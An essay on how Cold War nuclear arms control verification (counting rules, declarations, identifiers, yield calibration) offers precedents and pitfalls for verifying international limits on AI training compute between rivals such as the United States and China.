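# Arms control verification of countable items as a precedent for limited AI commitments

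## What the treaties limited and what an AI commitment would limit

In arms control, rival states agree to limit particular weapons or military activities, and each side needs a way to know whether the other is keeping the agreement. Monitoring is the collection of information about what another party has or does, whether by satellite, by inspectors or from the party's own reports. Verification is the judgment governments make, from that information and other evidence, about whether the party is complying. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* places this judgment at the political level, where officials decide whether something instruments have recorded, such as a new building or a missing missile, amounts to a violation.

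*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), lists the purposes of a verification system. It should detect violations, deter them by ensuring that a cheating state can never be sure of going unnoticed, and give honest states a way to show that they are honest.

People who want international limits on artificial intelligence have looked to the arms control record for guidance, often to its nuclear part. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy, is digital and hard to detect, and is developed in large part by non-state actors. Hatz replies that mismatches are informative too, because it is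 useful to learn that a successful nuclear measure would fail for AI. This seems right, provided that the AI commitment is specific enough to compare. A limited AI commitment is specific enough because it binds rivals on one specified input, system or act and does not cover the overall objectives of AI systems.

### Possession and intention

Arms control verification dealt with a government's weapons rather than its plans for using them. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the United States Congress, describes the task as determining whether another country's forces or activities fall within an agreement's bounds. She mentions the other side's intent only as background. After the Cold War, she writes, Washington and Moscow may each have had more confidence that the other meant to comply, but both still wanted to monitor the forces.

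Treaties limited hardware partly because it takes time to build. A government can change its mind in an afternoon without leaving a trace, but digging a hundred missile silos takes months or years, and the other side has a chance of seeing the work. According to Woolf, the United States has called a treaty effectively verifiable when it could detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond and offset the threat. Limits on hardware suit that standard and guard against breakout, a move from compliance to a significant advantage before the other side can respond.

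*Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein et al., 2026) explains that negotiators wanted to preserve a military balance in which neither side could disarm the other with a surprise strike. Whether such a strike is possible depends on how many weapons are ready to launch, not on what either side intends. The treaties therefore counted mainly missiles, submarines and bombers, and counted warheads only indirectly, through accounting rules. Negotiators largely left stored warheads unrestricted because those warheads could not be used in a surprise first strike.

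Some activities were easier to monitor than others. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. The number mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks article on what this history means for AI, recounts how the two sides ended up with a treaty that left out underground tests. The treaty covered the tests they could check from a distance.

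### The agreements

To verify the first strategic agreements, each side relied on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, radars and other remote sensors. SALT I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972, froze the number of strategic ballistic missiles at 1972 levels for five years and barred new land-based silos, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. SALT II, from 1979, capped strategic delivery vehicles (long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers) at 2,400, and the cap was to fall to 2,250 by the end of 1981. The United States never ratified SALT II, but both sides formally observed its main limits until 1986, according to the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties*.

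On-site inspections began with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. It required both sides to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, and it let each side inspect the other's missile bases and destruction sites. START I, signed in 1991, limited each side to 1,600 deployed long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. Its inspection protocol ran to 74 pages, and Mayhew and colleagues call its verification regime by far the most detailed up to that time.

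New START followed in 2010 with simpler inspections and lower limits. It allowed each side up to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads counted on them, and 800 launchers and bombers whether deployed or not (treaty text in Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *New START Treaty*). Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor (Perry World House, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*, 2026).

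Two agreements with many more parties cover other weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons, and its members declare relevant facilities, destroy their stockpiles under observation and accept inspections from an international organization. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspection system. Because the same chemical or microbe may have industrial, medical or military uses, both conventions define what they ban partly by purpose, which is the closest the arms control record comes to a test of intention.

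### Arms control between rivals, safeguards on civilian material

Another kind of nuclear verification developed alongside these treaties. Under a system called safeguards, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, check that countries have not diverted nuclear material from civilian programs to weapons. *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay by Panda and James McKeon (Panda, 2026), calls this intra-state verification because it concerns what happens inside one country's energy program. Arms control is inter-state verification, in which the parties check each other's compliance with agreed restrictions. Panda and McKeon, who both come from nuclear policy, complain that AI thinkers "appear to flow freely between both."

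The Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties* explains the success of nuclear nonproliferation by saying that adversaries needed to verify the number of warheads and to know whether a nuclear device was for a weapon or a power plant. Verifying the number of warheads is an arms control problem, and determining what a device is for is a safeguards problem.

Nuclear safeguards and arms control differ in who inspects whom. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities, but the recognized nuclear powers do not have the same obligation. Arms control is usually reciprocal, and UNIDIR notes that a party that wants deep access to others must accept equal access to itself. Mayhew and colleagues suggest that safeguards came earlier because the civilian nuclear sector is less sensitive than matters that bear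 directly on national security. The Stimson Center sums up the difference in attitude with two slogans, "trust but verify" for the superpowers and "never trust, just verify" for the inspectors of peaceful material.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the strongest widely used verification system of each type, though these systems faced at most a few known attempts at serious violations. Undetected violations would not appear in this record. The earlier, weaker form of safeguards did fail. It focused on facilities that states had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite inspections.

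An agreement on AI between the United States and China would resemble each model only in part. Like nuclear fuel, advanced chips have mostly civilian uses and sit in company buildings. But the parties would be two powerful rivals, each guarding its secrets from the other, and neither would accept one-sided inspections. Baker's list of similarities between the fields includes features of both models: nationwide inventories of dual-use items (items with both permitted and prohibited uses) and adversaries with ample resources for cheating.

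An AI agreement could still borrow from the IAEA. Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* goes through the agency's tools one at a time for that purpose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adopts the agency's distinction between correctness (whether what a state has reported is accurate) and completeness (whether it has left anything out). Both questions would arise for chips. But rivals would not necessarily accept from each other the verification that a country without nuclear weapons accepts from the agency.

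### What there is to limit in AI

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called model weights. In training, a program repeatedly gives the network examples or tasks, scores its output, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. Training uses an enormous quantity of data and produces a file of weights that people can copy like any other file.

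Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It equals the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the number of seconds. If 10,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for 100 days (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds), the total is about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Half as many chips running for twice as long would reach the same total.

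After training a model, the developer puts it to use, which is called deployment. Running a trained model to get answers from it is called inference. Before deployment, and often after it, developers and outside testers carry out evaluations, which are tests of what a system can do or tends to do.

Nobody can yet read what an AI system is trying to achieve from its weights. The author of an ordinary chess program writes down what counts as winning, and another programmer can find that line of code. A neural network has no such line. Training keeps whatever adjustments improve the score, and many different sets of weights can score equally well on the training examples but behave differently in situations the examples never covered. If a network has something like an objective, it is spread across billions of unlabeled numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer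 networks into parts that people can understand. But according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026), their findings are not yet accepted across the field, and weights and code give no external sign of whether a model would escalate a conflict.

So the old difficulty with intentions returns, in a machine. Arms control got around it by counting hardware, and AI has hardware too.

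### Inputs and behavior

A commitment on AI inputs limits the physical resources used to make or run AI systems, such as chips and the computation they perform, while a commitment on AI behavior limits what the systems do.

War on the Rocks gives an example of an input commitment. The United States and China would each agree to declare in advance any training run above a specified quantity of computation on covered chips. Either side could still train a model of any size if it gave notice and accepted monitoring. According to the article, the agreement is plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, because a leader confident of keeping its lead would have no reason to give warning. Monitors could observe data centers and their power supplies, which are visible, and the agreement could require operators to produce logs of how they used the machines.

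The United States and China have already made a promise about behavior. In 2024 they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons," according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), an article on their later AI talks, which have no verification mechanism. An officer in one command post might weigh a machine's recommendation before deciding, while an officer in another might approve whatever the machine recommends. The buildings, chips and model weights could be identical in both posts, so counting them would not show an inspector which post was keeping the promise.

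Some proposals combine limits on countable inputs with tests of behavior. One of Baker's sample rules would halt the training of a large model once its offensive cyber capabilities reached a set level on an objective benchmark. Training uses countable chips, but an evaluation result would trigger the halt. Rules on how a state may use its chips raise a related problem. *If you can't trust, then verify* describes a hypothetical agreement that lets each side use its racks of computers for only some purposes. The racks can stay in place while their purpose changes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a state in control of its own data centers might blur the difference between training and inference, or split a large training run among several small, innocent-looking sites. Input commitments are easier to check than behavior commitments, but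 they get harder to check as they move from limiting how many chips a state owns to limiting what the chips do.

Woolf divides a verification regime into treaty language, monitoring, analysis, evaluation of the evidence, and resolution of disputes. A somewhat finer division helps in a comparison with AI. It starts with the counted item, which is the object or quantity that an agreement limits, and the counting rule, which sets how much each item adds to a party's total. The next part is declarations, in which a party reports what it holds. Unique identifiers tie each physical item to an entry in the declaration, and outside monitoring tests the report. The remaining parts are on-site inspection, the treatment of dual-use goods, the protection of secrets that have no bearing on compliance, and the judgment of a suspected breach and the response to it.

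## Choosing what to count and writing the counting rule

Negotiators in strategic arms control cared about how much destruction each side could deliver, which they could not observe directly. They had to choose an object to count as a proxy and agree how much each one would add to a party's total. Washington and Moscow did this four times between 1972 and 2010, and the unit gradually shifted from the launcher toward the warhead.

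### From launchers to warheads

SALT I counted launchers. Its *Interim Agreement* (1972), which covered offensive weapons, froze the number of silos for land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) at the existing 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. Submarine launch tubes had separate ceilings of 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. The United States started with 656 tubes and the Soviet Union with 740, and each had to retire an older launcher for every tube it added.

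Satellite images could show a silo but not how many warheads were on the missile inside it, so each side could count launchers, but not warheads, without the other's help. Rules for launchers were still hard to agree on. The Soviet delegation would not accept a common definition of a "heavy" missile, so the American delegation announced its own, which covered any ICBM with a volume significantly greater than that of the largest light ICBM then in service. The agreement contained no rule on mobile launchers and no limit on warheads per missile.

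That last gap mattered because a new type of missile, fitted with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), could release several warheads to strike separate targets. A reentry vehicle is the casing that protects one warhead as it falls through the atmosphere.

SALT II, the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, limited multiple-warhead missiles within its overall ceiling of 2,400. Each side could have a combined total of 1,320 multiple-warhead missile launchers and bombers with long-range cruise missiles. At most 1,200 of these could be multiple-warhead missile launchers, and at most 820 of those launchers could be for land-based missiles. From orbit, however, a missile with six warheads looks much like the same missile with one. The negotiators therefore agreed that once any missile of a type had flown with two or more independently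 targetable reentry vehicles, every missile of that type would count as a multiple-warhead missile. The Soviet SS-19 had flown both with one reentry vehicle and with several, so all SS-19s counted as multiple-warhead missiles.

The type rule overcounted on purpose. It worked because each side could watch the other's flight tests, and because neither military would trust a missile configuration that had never flown. The negotiators counted every ICBM launcher at two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, against the lower limits because silos there for single-warhead missiles resembled those for multiple-warhead ones. For aircraft, the parties asked for "functionally related observable differences," meaning visible features that show what an airplane can or cannot do. The Soviet Union agreed to give 31 tanker aircraft of a bomber design such features, so that the United States could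 tell by satellite that they were not bombers.

START I went further and assigned a number of warheads to each missile type. Every deployed missile of that type counted as that many warheads, whatever it actually carried. A separate memorandum listed the numbers for existing types. In the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty*, the ceiling of 6,000 applies to "attributed" warheads. At most 4,900 of those could be on ballistic missiles, including at most 1,540 on heavy ICBMs and 1,100 on mobile ICBMs. The Federation of American Scientists (1991) tabulated the opening data: 500 Minuteman III missiles counted as 1,500 warheads, 96 Trident II missiles as 768, and 308 Soviet SS-18s as 3,080.

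New missile types had no agreed warhead number yet, so they needed a formula. The basic rule counted each missile as carrying the largest number of reentry vehicles with which its type had flown. Simulating the release of a reentry vehicle in a test counted as releasing one. The treaty also set a minimum for new missiles with a single reentry vehicle and for those with several on a front section of existing design. The minimum was 40 percent of the payload weight the missile could throw, divided by the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on it and rounded down. A missile able to throw 2,500 kilograms, tested with one 220-kilogram reentry vehicle, would give 1,000 / 220 ≈ 4.5 and would count as at least four warheads. This minimum guarded against a party testing a big missile with one warhead and planning to add more later.

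Many bombers counted as fewer warheads than they could carry. The first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads each, and the first 180 Soviet ones as eight each. Beyond those limits, each such bomber counted as the number of cruise missiles it was equipped to carry. Every other nuclear bomber counted as one warhead. The opening data list 189 American cruise-missile bombers with 1,968 warheads (150 at ten each and 39 at twelve each) and 95 B-1 bombers with 95 warheads. *Reductions in the US Strategic Nuclear Arsenal*, a chart by Mehuron from the same period, lists the same number of B-1Bs with 1,520 warheads, or sixteen each.

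Attributed weapons could also remain in the count after the actual weapons were gone. Ukraine sent all its nuclear warheads to Russia in the 1990s, but it still had "START-accountable" weapons on its territory because it was still dismantling the missiles and bombers, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Russian/Soviet Strategic Nuclear Forces*.

New START stopped attributing a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. Under the treaty text reproduced by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the parties instead count the reentry vehicles on deployed missiles, which inspectors could check at the base. The parties kept an attribution rule for bombers but made it cruder than before, counting every deployed heavy bomber as one warhead.

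### One force under two rules

A hypothetical American force shows how much the total can depend on the counting rule. It has 10 Minuteman III missiles carrying one warhead each, 8 Trident II missiles carrying four each, 5 bombers with room for twelve nuclear cruise missiles each, and 2 bombers with room for sixteen nuclear bombs each. The example assumes that the United States has not used the START I procedure for lowering the number of warheads attributed to a missile type.

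| Part of the force | START I count | New START count | Weapons with every bomber full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Minuteman III | 10 × 3 = 30 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 10 |
| 8 Trident II | 8 × 8 = 64 | 8 × 4 = 32 | 32 |
| 5 cruise-missile bombers | 5 × 10 = 50 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 60 |
| 2 other nuclear bombers | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 32 |
| Total warheads | 146 | 49 | 134 |

The count for this force is two thirds lower under New START than under START I, although nobody has dismantled any weapons. START I overcounts the missiles and undercounts the bombers, and the errors happen to mostly cancel. New START counts the missiles exactly but counts only 7 weapons for bombers that can carry 92. Counting the weapons actually aboard the bombers would have been no better, because bombers ordinarily carry no nuclear weapons and the count would usually have been zero. There was also a strategic reason for leniency,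 since bombers take hours to reach their targets and are therefore poor weapons for the surprise strike that the treaties were meant to rule out.

Comparisons of headline limits therefore need care. A United States government fact sheet, *Central Warhead and Delivery Vehicle Limits of the New START Treaty*, puts New START's warhead limit 74 percent below START I's. The arithmetic is right (1,550 against 6,000), but the two numbers count different things. New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement*, a critique of the treaty, pointed out that the rule of counting each bomber as one warhead might let a party meet the new limit without removing any deployed warheads. This is a fair objection to how the treaty was advertised but a weaker one to the treaty itself, since each side knew the rule and could work out what the other's bombers could carry.

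The Arms Control Association's *Deter and Downsize* observes that both rules also excluded most of the weapons in the two stockpiles. The parties accepted these inaccuracies to get a count they could check. START I's rule let a verifier calculate the warhead total by counting missiles and looking up the number of warheads assigned to each type. New START's more accurate rule required someone to inspect the front end of a missile in person.

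### What makes a proxy good, and how SALT I's failed

Silos were nearly ideal items to count. A silo is a discrete object, so two honest observers arrive at the same number, and it is large enough to see from orbit. It also takes a long time to build, so counting under START I could wait until builders had poured the concrete or twelve months had passed since they started digging, whichever came first. A party that destroyed a silo could not secretly replace it. The number of silos was also a stable measure of military value as long as each silo held one missile with one warhead.

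A launcher that can fire several times is worth more than one that can fire once, so the treaties had to protect the link between launchers and missiles. SALT II banned rapid-reload systems and the storage of surplus missiles at launch sites. New START also banned rapid-reload systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Smaller items required more arbitrary rules. When a party stored missiles in separate stages, START I counted the first stage as the missile. It also treated a launch canister that left the factory with a missile inside as full until the owner fired the missile or removed it for elimination, so the owner could not argue that a canister on a base was probably empty.

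SALT I counted launchers, a proxy that failed to track military value but kept its other advantages. The encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* traces part of the problem to timing. The talks slipped from the fall of 1968 to late 1969, and during the delay the United States successfully tested multiple-warhead missiles, five years ahead of the Soviet Union. The negotiators then put no restrictions on them. Since the *Interim Agreement* expressly allowed modernization and replacement, either party could replace a single-warhead missile in a silo with a multiple-warhead one. Warhead numbers therefore kept growing without changing the launcher count.

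SALT I's limit on launchers did not limit warheads once the number per launcher could rise from one to ten. According to the START I opening data, in September 1990 the United States had 1,000 deployed ICBMs, slightly fewer than the silos SALT I had allowed it, and they counted for 2,450 warheads. Its 672 submarine missiles also fit under the old ceiling of 710, and they counted for 5,760 warheads. These warhead totals are the numbers attributed to the missiles under START I's counting rules. Part of the growth came after SALT I's five-year term had ended, so SALT I was not responsible for all of it.

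This required no cheating, and even perfect verification, with every silo in view every day, would not have prevented it. This failure probably matters more for AI than the better-known stories of hidden weapons, because AI developers have their own way of getting more out of each counted unit.

### A limit on a measured quantity

Silos can be counted, but some treaties limit an amount that has to be measured. Sometimes this is easy, as with the Chemical Weapons Convention's limits by weight on listed chemicals, which can be checked with a scale. Measurement was much harder under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which barred the United States and the Soviet Union from underground nuclear weapon tests with yields above 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. Each side's instruments recorded tremors from the other's tests, and analysts had to estimate the yield from those tremors.

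Seismologists relate magnitude to yield with the formula m = a + b × log₁₀(Y), where m is the seismic magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b are constants that depend on the rock and on the path the waves take. The difficulty was choosing the constant a for the main Soviet test site, in eastern Kazakhstan, where the rock is old and cold and passes seismic waves efficiently. The hotter rock beneath Nevada absorbs more of their energy, so an analyst who applied a formula calibrated in Nevada to a Soviet test would overestimate the yield. With b = 0.75, an uncorrected difference of 0.3 in magnitude inflates the estimate by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, so a lawful 100-kiloton test would appear to be about 250 kilotons.

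In the 1980s the Reagan administration reported that a number of Soviet tests were likely violations. Many seismologists, working from much the same records, disagreed and thought that the difference in geology explained most of the apparent excess. The negotiators had foreseen some of this, so the treaty called for each side to hand over geological data and the yields of certain past tests, which the other could use to calibrate its formula. But that exchange was to follow ratification, which did not come until 1990. The two governments had also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as a violation, because weapon designers cannot predict yields exactly.

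The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 addressed the calibration problem. The United States exploded a device in Nevada in August and the Soviet Union exploded one at Semipalatinsk in September, and a team from the other country measured each explosion at close range. The teams ran a cable down a hole near the device. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and electronics at the surface tracked how fast the intact length shrank. This gave the speed of the shock wave, from which the teams could calculate the yield. Each side could then compare this figure with what its distant seismometers recorded. A 1990 protocol added close-range measurement of larger tests to the treaty, which entered into force that December, sixteen years after it was signed.

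### Training compute as the counted item

Proposals for AI agreements often limit training compute, which, unlike AI behavior, has a unit of measurement. But compute, like explosive yield, is measured rather than counted, and it shares some of yield's problems.

There are two common ways to estimate training compute, and the first starts from the model. Training a standard language model takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per model weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Two of these run the model forward, and four work out and apply the corrections. A model with 4 × 10¹¹ weights trained on 4 × 10¹³ tokens needs about 6 × 4 × 10¹¹ × 4 × 10¹³ = 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For models that use only part of the network for each token, only the active weights count.

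An outsider is unlikely to know those numbers and would have to estimate the total from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the running time. The least certain figure is utilization, the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. If 30,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second run for 8 million seconds (about 93 days) at 40 percent utilization, the total is again 9.6 × 10²⁵, just within a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP. But if the other side knows only that utilization was between 30 and 50 percent, its estimate ranges from 7.2 × 10²⁵ to 1.2 × 10²⁶, and it cannot tell whether the run broke the limit. A treaty would also have to say whether a low-precision operation counts as a whole one, because many chips perform about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

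The arms control record suggests two solutions. The parties could calibrate, as in 1988. Each would train an agreed test model on a declared cluster while the other's engineers took measurements, and both would learn how power draw or running time relates to computation. Or they could attribute, as in START I, and treat every declared cluster as training at full speed whenever it has power, so nobody would need to know the utilization. The 30,000 chips would then count for 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP over those 93 days, regardless of use. That rule is easy to check but very harsh on a company that uses its chips to answer customers' questions. The START negotiators could overcount without hurting anyone's business because missile launchers have no commercial use.

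Several laws already use compute thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to developers of models above the same threshold. These laws use compute to decide who must report, test or publish, and none of them bans models above a certain size. A mistake near the threshold therefore means that a developer does some unnecessary paperwork or skips some that it should have done. Much more would depend on the same estimate under a treaty cap, because a mistake would mean a false accusation between rivals or a missed violation.

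### Why a compute threshold drifts

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, through better network designs, training methods and data. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. That means efficiency grew about 2.8 times a year, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 5.3 times.

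Suppose a treaty fixes the cap at 10²⁶ FLOP and efficiency triples each year. After two years, a compliant run at the cap can do what would have taken 3² × 10²⁶ = 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP when the treaty was signed. If efficiency instead improves sixfold each year, a little above the top of that range, the figure is 36 × 10²⁶. A fixed cap clearly allows more capable runs as efficiency improves, but these multiples are rough because a gain measured on small models may not carry over to large ones, and what counts as the same performance depends on the test.

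Like multiple warheads under SALT I, more efficient training raises the capability of each counted unit without violating the limit. If efficiency triples every year, it rises tenfold in about 25 months, which is equivalent to replacing a single-warhead missile with one that carries ten. The remedy in SALT II and START I does not carry over well. Those treaties could tie the count to flight tests because a new missile had to fly where foreign radars could watch it. But a research team can try out a better training method on a few hundred chips in a rented building, which is harder for other countries to observe.

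How much the drift matters depends on what the cap is for. If two rivals only want to stay level, drift that reaches both equally does little harm, and many improvements spread because engineers change jobs and publish papers. A side that kept a large improvement secret would still gain a hidden lead, much as the United States led for five years with multiple warheads. If the purpose is to keep every model below some dangerous level of capability, equal drift is still a problem, because both sides reach that level while complying with the cap. Advocates of compute caps tend to have this second purpose in mind, and a fixed cap serves it less well than the first.

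A limit on each site's compute can also miss a training run split across several sites. A developer could use five data centers that each perform 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for a total of 1.5 × 10²⁶. The sites do not need to exchange data constantly, because each can train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the developer merges the results. The rule therefore has to add up all the computation that went into a model's weights, wherever and whenever it took place. This also covers a developer who stops at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, renames the model and continues training. But a cumulative total is harder to verify, because an inspector at one site cannot see what the other four contributed.

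Developers also use more and more computation after pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of text. In reinforcement learning, a common later stage, the model attempts many problems and the developer's software strengthens whatever led to successful answers. Most of that computation goes into producing the attempts, which from outside looks like a model serving users. California's law counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the threshold. The AI Act's recitals include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which would cover a developer who uses a large model to write training data for a small one.

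Neither law counts the computation a finished model uses to answer questions. This is a large omission because many models now do better when they work at length before answering. A model that writes 10,000 words of working uses very roughly a hundred times the computation of one that writes 100, and its training total includes none of that computation. A rule that ignored this would let a party shift computation from training to use, but counting it would limit ordinary commercial service and require a way to add the fixed amount used in training to an amount that grows with use.

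### Revising the threshold

The obvious fix is to revise the threshold over time, which a regulator can do by itself. The AI Act lets the European Commission amend its threshold as technology changes, and California's law has a state agency review its definitions every year. Rivals, however, have to agree on each revision, which reopens the negotiation between them.

A cap of 10²⁶ would have to fall to 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years to cancel out threefold annual efficiency gains, or to 2.8 × 10²⁴ to cancel out sixfold gains. The parties would be arguing over a factor of four, and the best evidence for either rate would be in the laboratory methods they most want to keep from each other. The side with the better methods would gain from every month of delay. A falling cap would also cover smaller developers. After four years at the slower rate, it would be about 1.2 × 10²⁴, and the parties would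 have to monitor many more developers than the handful covered at the start.

START I offers a partial model for handling disagreement. If one side built a missile with a front section of fundamentally new design, a joint commission had to decide whether the 40-percent formula applied. Until the commission decided, the missile counted as carrying the largest number of reentry vehicles it had flown with, and neither side could introduce more than two such types. The treaty thus kept a rule in force during the dispute and limited the damage the dispute could do. An AI treaty could similarly lower its cap by a set factor each year unless both sides agreed otherwise. That seems better than a fixed cap, though the hard bargaining would shift to the choice of factor, and the error from a wrong factor would compound each year.

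Nuclear negotiators had the advantage of a subject that changed slowly. New START's limit of 1,550 warheads stayed the same from its signature in 2010 until the treaty expired in 2026. The talks that produced SALT I lasted about two and a half years. If AI efficiency tripled every year, it would improve almost sixteenfold during talks of that length.

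## Declarations, identifiers and monitoring from outside

A counting rule is of little use until someone knows how many objects there are. Under the strategic treaties, each side reported its own holdings and the other side looked for errors and lies. A side could file a false report, but the reports still made cheating harder because they gave satellite analysts and inspectors specific claims to check.

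### The record of a single missile

New START relied on a shared database. According to the State Department's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, each side had 45 days after the treaty entered into force to send the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bombers, with their types and locations. Each side then had to report most changes within five days and send a complete update every six months.

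When Russia built a solid-fueled missile for a mobile launcher, it had to tell the United States the missile's type, its unique identifier and the factory's coordinates at least 48 hours before the missile left the factory. This gave American analysts time to point a satellite at the site. The missile could then spend at most 30 days in transit between declared facilities. Russia had five days after it arrived to report the move, and the database entries for both facilities were updated. When a crew loaded the missile onto its launcher, Russia reported it as deployed. If the crew removed it for maintenance, both the missile and the launcher became non-deployed, and Russia had to report that too. The record ended when the missile was launched in a test or destroyed by an agreed method.

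The unique identifier is a string of letters and numbers that the owner puts on the missile's first stage. The owner may never change it or repeat it on another missile. If the missile is in a launch canister, the canister carries a copy. Under START I, the U.S. State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers* applied only to ICBMs for mobile launchers, which are the easiest to move and hide. New START extended the requirement to every ICBM, submarine-launched missile and heavy bomber, even though, as the Arms Control Association points out, its verification system was simpler and cheaper overall than START I's. The United States planned to use its bombers' existing tail numbers as their identifiers.

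Identifiers let inspectors detect substitutions that a count would miss. Suppose a base has ten declared missiles, and its commander secretly sends one elsewhere and puts an undeclared missile in its place. An inspector who only counts will find the expected ten, but an inspector who also reads the identifiers will find a missile that is not on the list.

The messages followed fixed formats. A blank U.S. Department of Defense form for announcing a prototype missile has fields for the missile's length and diameter to the centimeter, its identifier, its location and the date of the change. Warhead numbers were the main exception to the five-day rule. Each party reported them only in the six-monthly updates, so between updates the other side had to infer them from missile movements.

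By 2012 the two countries had exchanged more than 2,300 notifications, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. By early 2021 the totals were 21,727 notifications, or about six a day for ten years, and 328 on-site inspections, according to department figures cited in the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*. A party running a secret force would have had to keep all its messages consistent with each other and with whatever the other side's satellites photographed.

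### What a false declaration gives away

The parties had a legal duty to report accurately, separate from the duty to stay within the limits. A party that lied about the location of one missile was in breach even if its true total was well under the limit.

Declarations reduce how much an observer has to find to show a violation. Without them, an observer would have had to find 701 deployed missiles and bombers to show a breach of the 700 limit, and be sure that none had been counted twice. If a base was declared to hold nine missiles, finding a tenth there was enough. The treaty also restricted where the weapons could be. Non-deployed missiles had to be at declared facilities of particular kinds or in transit between them, so a missile in an unlisted warehouse was evidence of a breach whatever the overall total. Mobile launchers on field deployment were an exception, because the parties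 considered them harder to destroy in a first strike and did not want to hamper their operation.

Russia's suspension of the treaty offers a rough test of how much the declarations contributed. On-site inspections had already stopped in April 2020 because of the pandemic. A year later, the Federation of American Scientists judged that notifications and national technical means had provided adequate verification without them, though both sides were then relying on information that nine years of inspections had helped confirm. On February 28, 2023, Russia also stopped sending notifications and data. The United States withheld its data update that March and began withholding notifications in June.

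Almost two years after Russia suspended its participation in New START, the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expressed high confidence that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the treaty's limits in 2024. But Russia had been close to the warhead limit in its last data update, and the department thought Russia might have exceeded it by a small number for parts of the year. The Deep Cuts Commission's *New START's Uncertain Future* (2023) had already judged that each side could probably still count the other's missiles, launchers and bombers fairly well with national technical means, but that confidence about warheads would fade.

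Notifications had indirectly helped track the number of deployed warheads. If Russia reported that a missile had gone into storage, or that a submarine had unloaded its missiles for long-term maintenance, the warheads on those missiles left the deployed total too. The U.S. State Department also credits inspections with deterring false warhead declarations, since Russia knew that an inspector might check any missile it lied about. The department concedes that restoring all the verification measures would still have left some uncertainty about the exact number of warheads.

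Satellites alone could therefore rule out a large violation but not a small one. This uncertainty was tolerable for nuclear forces of this size, and the State Department did not regard the noncompliance as a threat to American security. The same uncertainty would be tolerable in an AI agreement only if slightly exceeding the limit brought a small advantage.

### Keeping the forces visible

According to Woolf, the United States and Russia collected most of the information they needed through national technical means. These systems work only if the other side does not interfere with them. In 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. Twelve years later, in SALT I, the two countries agreed not to interfere with each other's spy satellites.

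New START kept the rule that neither party could destroy, blind or jam the other's monitoring systems, as long as those systems operated consistently with international law. It also barred concealment that impeded verification, specifically including hiding missiles and launchers at test ranges. The parties could still use weather shelters and their usual covers at missile bases, because banning them would have disrupted normal operations.

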